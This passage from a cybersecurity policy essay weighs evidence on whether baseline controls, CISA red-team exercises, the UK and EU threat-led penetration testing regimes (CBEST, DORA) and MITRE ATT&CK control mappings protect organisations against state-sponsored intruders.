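These proportions are invented, but any similar mix would present the same problem. An insurer could tell a baseline that is useless against states from one that is perfect against them only if it could measure the attack success rate to within a percentage point and knew exactly how well the baseline worked against criminals. In the example, states carry out 1 per cent of the attacks but account for 80 of the 575 that succeed, or about 14 per cent. If a state steals something the organisation cannot replace or recall, those 80 may matter more than the other 495.

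The UK government says its Cyber Essentials scheme helps against "almost all cyber threats", while DSIT's evaluation warns that the scheme "does not address more advanced, targeted attacks". Both claims can be true if advanced attacks are rare. DSIT also cites an earlier study by Such and colleagues in which the scheme's five controls dealt with 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. That is an impressive result for a small business, but an intelligence service may need only one of the remaining vulnerabilities.

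Insurance data are especially poor evidence about espionage. Ransomware victims notice the attack and lose money immediately, so they make claims, but if a spy copies files without the victim knowing, there may never be a claim. A certified organisation with no claims might have kept a foreign intelligence service out, attracted no interest from one, or failed to notice an intrusion.

### How baselines can still hinder a state

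The case for baselines against states therefore depends more on reasoning than on statistics. One argument is that if an organisation fixes known flaws and protects its logins, an intelligence service may have to use a zero-day, recruit an insider or tamper with a supplier's product. Each of these takes time or money and carries a risk. For example, if a victim discovers the zero-day, the vendor can fix it for everyone, and the service loses access to other targets as well.

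Making attacks harder matters most for targets that a state would like to enter but can do without. A state with a limited number of skilled operators may pass over a well-protected supplier for a careless one. It is much less likely to give up on a target it considers a priority. A baseline probably delays attacks on such targets and forces the attacker to take more risks, but it may do little else.

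Baselines can also make a state intruder easier to find by reducing the number of ordinary incidents. Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts a day caused by common criminals and one caused by a foreign service, and its analysts have time to investigate 100. If they cannot tell which alert matters, they have about a 10 per cent chance of investigating the right one. If a baseline prevents nine-tenths of the ordinary incidents, 101 alerts remain, and the analysts will almost certainly investigate the one caused by the foreign service.

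Many false alarms in real networks come from employees doing unusual but legitimate work, as happened with the State Department's mailbox rule, and no baseline will eliminate those. An intruder who logs in with an administrator's genuine credentials may not trigger an alert at all. The organisation also has to use the time it saves on false alarms. If managers respond to the drop in alerts by cutting analysts, the alert a foreign intruder triggers may still go unread.

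## What red teams found inside defended networks

An organisation can test whether its analysts would read an important alert by having a red team set one off. The testers know what they did and when, so they can compare it with what the defenders noticed. They also know which attempts failed, something investigators of real intrusions rarely learn. CISA has a red team that attacks federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as water utilities, and has published a few detailed accounts of the results.

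### Five months inside a federal agency

In early 2023 the team began a SILENTSHIELD exercise against a large civilian agency, which CISA has not named. In these exercises, CISA's testers imitate a long operation by a foreign state without warning the defenders. One aim is to measure dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network undetected. Most red teams need permission, but federal law lets CISA look for weaknesses in agencies' systems without it. CISA reports that the exercise lasted about eight months. The team attacked for five months, then spent three helping the agency's staff work out what had happened and improve their defences.

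The team broke in by two routes. It first exploited a publicly known web server flaw that the agency had left unfixed for three months. This gave it control of a group of servers running the Solaris operating system, where it stayed for months. It could not move into the agency's Windows network because it had no logins for it. The team promptly told a few trusted insiders about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the update. About two weeks after the team got in, code for exploiting the flaw became public, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited it too.

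The other route was a phishing email that one employee fell for. From that employee's computer, the team searched shared folders and found a password file left by a former employee. Two of the accounts in it had wide administrative powers, and nobody had changed their passwords in more than eight years. The team used these accounts to reach domain compromise, which means control of the central accounts that govern an organisation's network. It could then open some of the agency's most sensitive servers, which had no noticeable extra protection.

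Next, the team looked for other organisations whose networks had trusted links with the agency's. At one federal partner it cracked a weak password, but the account had too few privileges to be much use there. That partner had a similar link to a second partner, where the team cracked the password of a more powerful account and got onto a machine. The second partner was exposed because someone at the original agency had fallen for a phishing email.

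CISA says the defenders did not detect the team during those five months, although several people had seen parts of the attack. Security software quarantined some of the team's tools, but staff did not always review its alerts. The administrators of the Solaris servers spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on the network without telling the SOC. The forensic specialists' report on the original break-in left out the administrators' work and how far the intruders had spread. The agency's monitoring also did not flag 8 gigabytes of traffic that a bug in one of the team's tools produced in a single afternoon.

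After meeting its main goals, the team also began to imitate less skilled attackers, hoping the defenders would notice, but they still did not. The intrusion went undetected until the testers revealed themselves to the SOC, so the agency's dwell time was at least five months. Dwell time is one of the measurements Tom Davis had asked for in 2009.

### Which failures an audit would have caught

CISA listed sixteen findings. Many were failures to do what NIST's baselines already require, such as fixing known flaws, managing old accounts and limiting what each account can do. Several firewalls were misconfigured or switched off by mistake. CISA matched many of its recommended fixes to the minimum practices that it and NIST recommend for every organisation. These problems are evidence that the agency neglected its baseline, and a competent audit could probably have found most of them more cheaply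 than a five-month attack did.

CISA also wrote that attack paths between organisations are "rarely identified or tested in regular assessments or audits", and attributed this to network ownership, legal agreements and suppliers' secrecy. An assessor normally looks at one agency's systems, so nobody may be responsible for checking the trusted connections from one organisation to the next. Better passwords, an ordinary requirement, would still have helped at the two partners.

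The agency's staff also discussed their investigations using accounts on the network that the red team controlled, so the team could watch them. The team could read the agency's detection rules on the computers it had compromised, and it put its tools in places the rules did not cover. When it saw administrators examining one of its tools, it reinstalled the tool elsewhere. An assessor could have confirmed that the agency had detection rules without asking who else could read them.

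Some of the controls worked where they were applied. An identity management system blocked several common ways of reusing stolen logins, and the team got around it partly by using accounts that the agency had never enrolled. Marsh McLennan's insurance data on multifactor login suggested a similar pattern.

The agency kept some logs for only 60 to 90 days, and NIST lets organisations choose how long to keep them. By the time the testers contacted the SOC, those logs would have been gone for the first two or three months of the five-month intrusion. The federal baseline is now six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones, according to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026). The guidance that set this baseline came out after the exercise, so it does not establish whether the agency was breaking a rule in 2023.

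Repeated tests by the same people can evidently become another checklist for defenders to satisfy, which is awkward for advocates of threat-informed security. The agency's defenders were used to catching its own red teams, which relied on particular methods. CISA used different ones and "sidestepped nearly all detections". After the defenders found one of CISA's tools, they wrote a rule that caught several similar programs but missed the six other kinds the team was using. CISA advised the agency to look for what nearly every intruder has to do, such as misusing logins and sending data out. The State Department's mailbox rule had worked on the same principle.

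The agency improved its defenses during the last three months of the exercise. It removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts, which are used by software rather than people, and rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch. Its staff also responded faster to techniques they knew. The exercise did not include a second surprise attack, so it did not test how the agency would have done against a new intruder.

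### Similar attacks on two organisations

In August 2026 CISA published *A Tale of Two SOCs* (AA26-237A), the nearest thing in the public record to a controlled comparison. CISA's red team had tested two organisations, which it called Organization A and Organization B, at the same time using "similar tradecraft", according to The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026).

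| | Organization A | Organization B |
|---|---|---|
| Sector | Government services | Water |
| First foothold | Four workstations | Three workstations |
| Defenders' response | None | Isolated the workstations in 2, 10 and 20 minutes |
| How the test continued | From the team's own foothold | From a computer that insiders provided |
| Domain compromise | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive business systems and cloud services | Reached | Reached |

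*Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) and *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (WaterISAC, 2026) both give the three response times. WaterISAC is the water sector's body for sharing security information.

At A, the team found a web application that still had default passwords and used it to send phishing emails from one of A's addresses. It then took over the domain through settings that let ordinary users obtain credentials in other people's names. Elsewhere it found passwords stored in plain text and cloud access keys that never expired. The testers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them. They also recorded keystrokes and screens on SOC computers (Paganini, 2026, *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*).

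A's software had raised alerts about the intrusion, but they were rated low or medium and were hidden among thousands of false alarms from normal business operations, many of them rated higher. A's several SOCs used different security tools, and none could see what the others saw. In one case, analysts looked at a genuine alert from a server, could not work out who owned the server, and closed the alert as a false alarm.

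The alert that B acted on was also only of medium severity, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), a short news brief. B's staff investigated it, isolated the three computers, worked with their engineers, and wiped the machines before returning them to users. This cut off the red team's access, so CISA switched to an assume-breach test. Insiders who knew about the exercise ran one of the team's programs on an ordinary computer to recreate that access.

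From that computer, the team found a readable password in a configuration file and used the associated account to take over B's domain. The team also reached a machine that connected the office network to the industrial equipment network. That machine could not connect out to the internet, which stopped the team from controlling it remotely, and the SOC isolated it. The team never entered the industrial systems, but it gained access to every employee's mailbox in B's cloud services. B's monitoring detected unusual activity there only after the team had gained access.

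### Why one organisation noticed

CISA attributed the difference to people and procedures. B knew what normal activity on its network looked like and had tuned its alerts to flag departures from it. Its analysts also had the authority to act. A's analysts had no written procedure for escalating problems, and Paganini writes that they tended to wait when they were unsure. CISA recommended that SOC staff have "clear authority unhindered by bureaucracy" to contain incidents.

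This explanation is plausible, and the failures at A closely match those at the SILENTSHIELD agency, where separate teams also did not share what they knew. But B had better-tuned alerts, clearer authority and better coordination, and A lacked all three, so the comparison cannot show which advantage mattered most. A difference between the attacks might also matter, because the phishing emails at A came from an internal address, which employees and security software may be more inclined to trust.

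Crystal Morin of Sysdig, a security company, overstated the case in IT Pro's *The perfect SOC* by saying that the gap "had nothing to do with tools or maturity". A's disconnected tools were part of its problem, and knowing what is normal on one's own network is surely a kind of maturity. WaterISAC's narrower point, that B succeeded because of alert, empowered staff and not a larger budget, is easier to accept, and it is encouraging for small utilities that cannot afford many more tools.

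Both organisations could have told an auditor or an insurer that they had a SOC and monitoring software on their computers. They would probably have fallen into the same category in Marsh McLennan's questionnaire data, but the simulated attack revealed the difference between them within minutes.

B's fast response would be less reassuring against a state, which can keep trying. Suppose B catches nine phishing attacks in ten before they spread, and a foreign service makes ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. The real chance of a breach might be lower, because the first few attempts would alert B's staff and might expose the attacker's tools, or higher, because a state could avoid phishing and get in through a supplier or an insider. Once inside, it could find the readable password as CISA's team did.

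### Tests of other networks and of weapons

CISA's other published tests had similar results, though they are described in less detail. CISA (2023) described a 2022 exercise at a large critical infrastructure organisation with "a mature cyber posture", where the team kept its access and moved between several distant sites. WTOP's *America 250* (2026) reports that multifactor login, an ordinary control, stopped the testers at one key system. But the organisation never detected the wider activity, even when the testers tried to provoke a response.

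CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes another exercise, in which the red team entered a critical infrastructure organisation's network through something left over from an earlier security assessment. The team compromised the domain and reached a dashboard for industrial equipment. The defenders found early evidence of the team but did not act on it promptly. Testers have to remove whatever they install, and the organisation has to check that they did.

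Similar weaknesses turn up in networks with no evidence of a break-in. CISA (2025) describes a search for real intruders that the agency and the US Coast Guard carried out at an organisation's invitation. They found no sign of an intruder, but they did find insecurely stored passwords, administrator passwords shared across many workstations, and poor separation between office and industrial networks. They also found insufficient logging, which makes it harder to rule out an intrusion.

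Tests of American weapons produced similar results. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed Pentagon tests from 2012 to 2017 and found that testers routinely discovered serious vulnerabilities in weapons under development. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. According to one test report, the developers had fixed only one of 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment.

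Weapons programme officials told GAO they believed their systems were secure, and they dismissed some test results as unrealistic. That objection can be fair when testers start with help a real attacker would not have, but it is much weaker when they get in by guessing a password, which a foreign intelligence service could also do.

### What testers cannot try

These cases are too few to show how often American organisations would fail such a test. Apart from SILENTSHIELD, CISA's red-team tests generally depend on organisations asking for them, and those that ask may be more worried about their security, or more confident in it, than most. Starks notes that CISA has published few accounts since its first in 2023. CISA may well choose the exercises with the clearest lessons, which are less likely to include tests that the defenders passed without incident. Some financial regulators require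 such tests, so those tests include firms that would never have volunteered.

Testers also have to obey the law and avoid doing damage. CISA's team told the SILENTSHIELD agency about its unpatched server, which a spy would not have done. The team also left the system logs alone so that the defenders could reconstruct the attack, and the defenders still struggled. A foreign intelligence service could erase the logs, recruit an insider or tamper with a supplier's product, and it could keep going for years instead of the five months CISA's team had.

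Because of these limits, a red team's success is much stronger evidence than its failure about how an organisation would fare against a state. If CISA's team had stopped after Organization B's SOC isolated the three workstations, B could have reported that its defences had beaten a government red team within 20 minutes, even though the configuration file still contained a readable password that gave access to its whole domain.

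## Regulators that require intelligence-led attack tests

Financial regulators in Britain and the European Union choose which firms must undergo threat-led penetration testing, and they oversee each test from start to finish. In these tests, a red team attacks a firm's live systems in the way that intelligence suggests its likely attackers would.

The Bank of England has run its CBEST programme since 2014. Andrew Gracie, the Bank official who introduced it, said the results should give "a direct readout on a firm's capability to withstand cyber-attacks", according to Private Banker International. Tests have no fixed interval. According to the Bank's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a firm takes a test when regulators ask for one as part of their supervision or after an incident, or when it volunteers and they agree.

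The European Central Bank's TIBER-EU is a similar framework, which individual countries adapt for their own financial firms. The EU then made such tests a legal duty through its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Article 26, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires the firms that authorities select to run a test at least every three years, though an authority can require a firm to test more often or allow it to test less often.

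The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and closely follows TIBER-EU. It covers the most important banks, large payment companies and insurers, the main trading venues, and the institutions that settle trades. An authority can exempt a firm whose size or risk does not justify a test. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that American regulators concentrate instead on tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an imagined attack.

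### One test from start to finish

When an authority tells a large European bank to run a test, the bank forms a control group of a few senior people to manage the test in secret, and gives the project a code name. Within six months, the bank must propose a scope that lists all its critical or important functions, such as making payments, and explains why it wants to leave any of them out. The bank's management body and the authority must both approve the list. CBEST gives firms less choice, because the regulator picks the services to test and the firm then identifies the systems behind them.

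The bank then hires an outside company to gather intelligence. The company looks for anything that would help an attacker, such as leaked passwords, web addresses that resemble the bank's, and revealing posts by employees. It also studies who might attack the bank, why, and how. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law. Firms tested under CBEST therefore give the intelligence company information about their organisation and systems that it could not gather in the time available.

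An intelligence company that finds a serious weakness during a CBEST assessment must tell the firm immediately, and the firm may fix it. The testers can later proceed as if the weakness were still there, so the firm doesn't have to leave it open to real attackers.

The company then proposes scenarios, and the head of the control group chooses at least three that involve different attackers and methods. At least one must threaten the availability of a service, one the integrity of data and one the confidentiality of information. The bank might choose a criminal gang that shuts down its payments, a foreign service that alters records through a software supplier, and an employee who copies customer files. One scenario may be based on a threat nobody has seen yet. CBEST requires firms to consider malicious insiders and compromised suppliers in every test, both of which matter when the attacker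 is an intelligence service.

The attack lasts at least twelve weeks. The only people who may know about it are the control group, the bank's management body, the testers, the intelligence company and the authority. The SOC does not know, so if its analysts notice the testers, they respond as they would to a real intruder. The control group steps in only if the response risks going too far, for example if someone is about to shut down the payment system.

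Testers who get stuck can ask the control group for a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network. CISA's team had similar help at Organization B after the SOC had isolated its computers. Without a leg-up, a bank with a strong outer defence might learn nothing about what an intruder could do inside. The testers must list every leg-up in their report so that readers can tell which parts of the attack succeeded without help.

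Leg-ups also make up for some of the difference between a test and a state operation. EU rules normally require at least three outside testers, who could do 36 person-weeks of work in twelve weeks. RAND's standard operation by a leading cyber power has 100 people for a year, or about 5,200 person-weeks, which is more than 140 times as much. A leg-up gives testers access that a state might have gained through patience, but not a state's stock of zero-days.

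The defenders learn about the test only when the attack is over. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders then write their own, which goes through the attack step by step and gives the log entries for whatever they detected. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two sides must replay it together. If the testers copied a password file, for example, the defenders can check whether an alert fired, who saw it and why nobody acted. Both sides then work together on attacks that the testers had no chance to try, an exercise known as purple teaming.

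Finally, the bank sends the authority a summary and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the underlying cause, the proposed repair, the staff responsible and the risk of not fixing it. The authority issues an attestation, which helps authorities in other EU countries recognise the test. The rules do not require a second attack to check the repairs, so the next full test may be three years away.

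The attestation must include the date of the test, the functions it covered, how long the attack lasted and whether the bank used its own testers. It does not have to include whether the testers reached their goals. A bank that lost control of its payment system could therefore receive much the same attestation as one that caught every intrusion on the first day. Like the Justice Department's A-plus, the attestation is not proof of good security. Not requiring the result is reasonable in a scheme meant to help firms learn, because a pass mark would encourage them to arrange easy tests.

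### The same weaknesses every year

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) summarises 13 assessments, in which the testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per firm. The testers most often imitated capable state services, organised criminals and malicious insiders. Many of the weaknesses they exploited were ordinary:

- unpatched or badly configured systems
- weak passwords, and passwords stored in spreadsheets or open shared folders
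- accounts with more access than their users needed
- poorly tuned alerts, and monitoring that missed data leaving the network
- networks without enough internal barriers
- helpdesks that did not check who was calling

The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) had described nearly the same problems. It also reported that some firms failed to contain the testers after detecting them, and that a lack of suitable communication channels could let an intruder watch the defenders coordinate their response. CISA's team had done this in its SILENTSHIELD exercise. The *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) had "again" stressed basic security practices.

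These findings support the case for baselines, since firms that properly followed an ordinary checklist would have closed many of these routes. The same weaknesses also limit what the tests can reveal about a firm's defences against states. If a team imitating a foreign intelligence service gets in with a password from a spreadsheet, it has no need to try anything harder, so the firm doesn't find out how it would have coped with the service's better methods.

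The repetition does not establish that the tests don't work. The reports cover the firms tested in each cycle, which may be different firms each year, and neither the 2024 nor the 2025 report has figures on whether a firm did better in its second test than in its first. The public record is also short. Linklaters' *Cyber focus UK regulators publish 2023 CBEST findings* (2023) explains that until then the regulators had shared the results only with the firms that took part.

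The best evidence of progress, though weak, is in how firms handle threat intelligence. In 2024, collecting and using intelligence day to day was among their weakest areas, while in 2025 most firms rated it as their strongest. But the firms scored themselves in 2025, and the change may just reflect a different group of firms.

The EU rules are too recent to provide results from repeated tests, because they took effect in July 2025 and a firm normally has three years between tests. TIBER-EU has been in use for longer. The European Commission cites experience with it to justify several rules, including the twelve-week minimum, but gives no results from repeated tests.

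Regulators could probably produce better evidence from reports they already receive. Under the EU rules, each summary records which goals the testers reached, what the defenders detected and how many leg-ups the testers needed. An authority could publish averages for firms on their first, second and third tests without naming the firms. Any two tests would be hard to compare because the testers and scenarios differ, but a large improvement across many firms would still be informative.

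### FedRAMP's looser requirement

FedRAMP's red-team control, CA-8(2), leaves nearly every important decision to the cloud provider.

| | CBEST | EU rules | FedRAMP's CA-8(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Regulator picks the services | Firm proposes, authority approves | Provider defines the exercise |
| Threat intelligence | From an accredited outside company | From an outside company | Not mentioned |
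| Length | About 14 weeks, with planning and review | At least 12 weeks of attack | No minimum |
| Testers | Accredited outside company | Outside testers at least every third test | Provider's own staff allowed |
| Oversight | Regulator, throughout | Authority, throughout | Outside assessor must vouch for the plan if the provider uses its own staff |

Suppose one cloud provider's staff send a simulated phishing email to 200 colleagues and count how many click on the link. Another provider hires specialists to spend four months trying to reach its customers' data. Both have simulated an attacker's attempt to compromise their systems, so both can claim to have met the control. An assessor might object to the first exercise but would find little support in the control's wording.

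This flexibility has some merit, because a small provider with one simple product may not need a four-month campaign, and a requirement that only large companies could afford would keep others out of the federal market. But an agency told only that a provider meets CA-8(2) does not know which kind of exercise the provider ran.

### How to stop a required test from becoming a formality

A fixed minimum length and outside approval of the scope prevent very short or narrow tests. The firm still has an incentive to look good, and in both Britain and the EU it hires and pays its testers. Microsoft had the same arrangement with Kratos, which assessed its government cloud.

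The Bank of England evidently expects some firms to cheat. It tells testers to report a firm that leaves vulnerable systems out of the scope, warns its security operations centre about the test, alters the final report or presses them for a good result. Firms must also report testers who manipulate the process. The Bank can ask for every draft, which makes it harder to soften a finding between drafts.

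Familiarity can weaken a test too, as it did at the SILENTSHIELD agency. The Bank of England strongly encourages firms to change testers between assessments, and its regulators will ask for an explanation if they don't. The EU rules let a bank use its own testers if the authority approves, but require external testers for at least every third test. A team that includes both bank staff and external testers counts as internal.

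A regulator has to contribute intelligence as well as rules, because governments know things about foreign intelligence services that a private company cannot find out. A scenario based only on public reports will tend to imitate attackers who have already been caught. Gracie promised that CBEST would draw on the best intelligence "from government and elsewhere". EU authorities may provide a general account of the threats to their country's financial sector, which the intelligence company then adapts to the firm.

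Regulators also have to ensure that testers are competent, since a bank that wants an easy test could otherwise hire a weak team. The Bank of England accredits testing companies, which must employ people who have passed examinations in simulated attacks. The EU rules instead require an outside team to have a manager with at least five years' experience in this kind of testing and two other testers with at least two years each. Between them, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments.

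Confidentiality keeps the test realistic and also protects the firm. A collection of reports on how to break into every major bank would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service, so CBEST firms remove technical details such as system names before they send their reports to the regulator. Firms may also be less open if the official who watches the test later decides whether to penalise them. The EU rules strongly encourage authorities not to have the same officials manage a firm's test and supervise the firm while the test lasts. The firm's supervisors still see the remediation plan, which they need in order to check that the firm carries it out.

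Even a well-designed test can become routine. A bank could satisfy every article of the EU regulation, end the test as soon as the twelve weeks are up, and file a remediation plan that fixes each fault separately. The Bank of England's 2025 report warns that quick repairs often leave the underlying weakness in place. For instance, if the testers found a password in a spreadsheet, deleting the spreadsheet would resolve the finding, but staff might keep saving passwords in spreadsheets because they still had nowhere better to put them.

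### Outages, cost and a shortage of testers

The European Commission accepts that testing attacks on banks' live systems could crash them, interrupt services, or destroy or expose data. Its rules require the control group to assess these risks beforehand and allow the group to suspend the test in exceptional circumstances. Testers must carry insurance against their own negligence and remove every backdoor they install.

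A copy of the system would be safer to attack, but it would lack the forgotten accounts and busy analysts that determine whether many real intrusions succeed. The usual compromise is for testers to stop once they could do serious damage. The bank learns that an attacker could have got that far, but not how well it would recover.

The tests are also expensive. An average CBEST takes nine to twelve months and occupies senior staff and two outside companies. Regulators limit the expense mainly by requiring tests only where a failure would hurt many other people. The EU rules also favour joint tests for firms in the same group that share systems, if this saves money without weakening the test. In 2024 the British regulators introduced STAR-FS, a related framework that extends this kind of testing to a wider range of firms.

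The shortage of qualified testers is harder to solve. The Bank of England lists their availability among the factors that determine how long a CBEST takes, and it presses firms to change testers, so a firm cannot simply book the same team again. EU rules let a bank hire testers with less than the required experience in exceptional circumstances, provided it takes and records measures to reduce the extra risk. This allows tests to go ahead, but if a less experienced team fails to get in, neither the bank nor its regulator can tell whether the defences would have stopped a more capable attacker.

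## Choosing controls by how attackers operate

Few organisations can get a threat-led test, and those that get one have already bought most of their defences by the time the testers arrive. Threat mapping is a cheaper way to choose defences in advance. Analysts list the techniques that a likely attacker uses, judge how well each available control counters each technique, and look for gaps. *Threat modeling for optimal enterprise protections against known cybersecurity threats* calls this grid a capability coverage map. The Critical Security Controls came from similar reasoning, but a map lets other people check the reasoning and redo it for a different attacker.

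### How ATT&CK works

Most of these maps take their techniques from ATT&CK, which describes attacks at four levels of detail. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines them:

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | The attacker's goal at one stage | Obtain logins |
| Technique | A way of reaching that goal | Extract stored logins from the operating system |
| Sub-technique | A more specific version of the technique | Read them from the memory of the Windows process that handles logins |
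| Procedure | What a particular attacker actually did | Run a certain script to read that memory |

MITRE began the catalogue in 2013 for exercises in which its researchers imitated intruders already inside part of its network. The first public version had 96 techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version for office networks and cloud services has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and profiles of 178 attacker groups. The same release added techniques that involve AI, and an entry for a campaign in which attackers used AI to break into Mexican government systems.

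According to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), MITRE draws ATT&CK's entries mainly from public incident reports and must cite a source for every technique it attributes to a group. It does not accept leaked or classified material as evidence about groups. It does accept some techniques from published red-team research before anyone has reported a real attacker using them, because attackers often adopt such techniques. Most of ATT&CK's techniques have been observed in real attacks, but critics are slightly wrong to say that all of them have.

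### From techniques to controls

MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with member companies, produced the links between ATT&CK and NIST's catalogue. Its analysts start with the defences that ATT&CK recommends against a technique and look for NIST controls that match them. For example, they link "brute force", the technique of guessing passwords until one works, to the control that limits failed login attempts. A defender worried about a particular group can look up its techniques and then the controls linked to them.

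The links leave out controls that matter against a state. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* excludes the control families for training, audit logs, incident response, physical protection and personnel security. The Center wanted to map technical safeguards that block specific techniques, and it reasoned that logs only help detect attacks that have already succeeded. An organisation that ranked controls by their number of links would therefore put log retention and staff vetting last. Yet Microsoft's missing logs are why nobody knows how Storm-0558 got its key, and vetting is one of the few defences against a recruited insider. The Center also maps only whole controls, so NIST's red-team requirement, which is a control enhancement, gets no links of its own.

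The links also go out of date, because MITRE revises ATT&CK twice a year and NIST occasionally revises its controls. Bergeron (2024), in *The Best Defense is a Security Capability Mapped to ATT&CK*, counted 107 techniques added and 480 modified between versions 9 and 16, a span of about three years. She announced that the Center would release an updated mapping every six weeks, rotating through its frameworks. The newest NIST mapping at the time was for version 14.1, and ATT&CK has since reached version 20. In April 2026 MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so anyone who had measured coverage of the old tactic had to sort its techniques again. Infosec Institute's *How to map MITRE ATT&CK against security controls* quotes Jon Baker, the Center's research director, who called such mappings "often error prone and difficult to maintain".

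### A worked example

Suppose the imaginary agency that keeps manufacturers' drawings expects an attack by one foreign service. Public reports attribute five techniques to that service. The agency gives each a weight for how much it matters to stop it, with the weights adding up to ten, and considers four controls:

- hardware login keys
- isolation of the drawings server from office machines and the internet
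- decoy accounts and password files, which set off an alert when anyone uses them
- a banner that warns users, before they log in, that the system is for authorised use only

The analysts score a control 1 if it should largely defeat a technique, 0.5 if it should help and 0 if it should make no difference. They multiply each score by the technique's weight and add up the column. All the figures are invented.

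| Technique | Weight | Login keys | Isolated server | Decoys | Banner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing for a login | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Using a stolen login | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Finding passwords in files | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Moving between machines by remote login | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copying the drawings out | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **6.5** | **5.5** | **3.5** | **0** |
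| Cost | | $260,000 | $110,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Points per $10,000 | | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

Before cost is considered, the login keys rank first, followed by the isolated server, the decoys and the banner. Including cost reverses the order of the first three and leaves the banner last.

An auditor would see the list differently. NIST requires a warning banner in all three security baselines, so a missing banner would be recorded as a failure. NIST's catalogue also includes decoys, but no baseline requires them, so the agency could pass its assessment without any. The banner can help the government prosecute someone who misuses a system, but it will not deter a foreign spy.

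The scores are a poor guide to buying several controls together. The isolated server and the decoys total 9 points, but both help against stolen logins and remote movement. If the agency counts only the better control for each technique, the pair is worth 6.5 points. Neither control helps against phishing. Adding up points also treats the five techniques as separate problems. A thief who cannot copy the drawings out has failed, even if every earlier step succeeded, so a control that reliably blocked the copying would be worth far more than its score.

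FedRAMP's *Threat-Based Risk Profiling Methodology* (2022) uses the same kind of arithmetic on a much larger scale. Experts from several agencies rated how well each control protects against, detects or responds to attacks, using 686 pairings of tactics and techniques. Protection counts for 40 per cent of the rating, and detection and response for 30 per cent each. FedRAMP multiplies the rating by CISA's figure for the threat and adds up the products to rank the controls. It suggested that assessors might then examine only the controls above some threshold. This would save a lot of work, but FedRAMP bases the ranking on the most prevalent threats, so a control that mainly hinders a rare state operation could fall below the threshold.

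### How much the mapped controls cover

*An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques* (Rahman and Williams, 2022) provides the most detailed measurement. It uses the Center's links to compare 298 NIST controls with the 188 techniques then in ATT&CK. Only 101 of the controls were linked to any technique, and 53 techniques had no linked control. A set of 20 controls covered 134 techniques. On average, those 20 addressed 72 per cent of the techniques used by 98 per cent of the catalogued adversaries.

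These results are a good reason to implement some controls first, but they do not show that the other 197 are useless. The Center deliberately left out whole families of controls, including those for logs and staff vetting. The "adversaries" were also mostly pieces of malware (544) rather than groups (125).

Coverage varied greatly between stages of an attack. All nine techniques for getting data out of a network had at least one linked control, but only 10 of the 29 techniques for exploring a network did. Rahman and Williams thought blocking most of an attacker's preparation was impractical because it happens outside the victim's network.

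A link between a control and a technique also does not mean that the control is enough. Rahman and Williams counted a control as mitigating a technique if it might help even partly. The technique with the most linked controls (35) was the use of badly protected passwords and other credentials, but CISA's testers still found readable passwords in one network after another. In *Mapping Cyber Resiliency to the ATT&CK Framework*, Bodeau, Graubart and colleagues (2021) claimed only that the controls they mapped could have an effect if "properly tailored, implemented, and used".

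Defenders can test some controls by running an attack technique and seeing what happens, but the free detection rules and tests have large gaps. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) identified 42 techniques that hospitals and similar organisations should deal with first. Sigma, a public collection of detection rules, covered 29 per cent of them, and Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small ready-made attacks, covered 43 per cent. Organisations can write their own rules and tests, but many will depend on what is freely available.

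MITRE also tests commercial security products every year by imitating a known attacker. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) explains that MITRE separately counts the steps a product only records and those to which it adds context, such as what the attacker was trying to do. Only the steps with context would be reported as malicious. A product might record 95 steps out of 100 and flag 40, so its maker could truthfully claim 95 per cent visibility even though analysts would get no warning of most of the attack. The tests also don't cover how the customer's staff respond to alerts. At CISA's Organization A, staff had alerts and did not act on them.

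### Scoring a whole programme

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's INFORM assessment is meant to show how well an organisation uses threat information throughout its security work. It grew out of an earlier spreadsheet called M3TID, as Cunningham and Valenzuela (2026) describe in *From Insight to Impact*. An organisation answers an online questionnaire about three areas, which the Center's *Measure Threat Informed Defense* weights as follows: 35 per cent for intelligence about attackers, 40 per cent for defensive measures and 25 per cent for testing. Each area also gets one of five maturity levels, much like the levels inspectors general give federal agencies.

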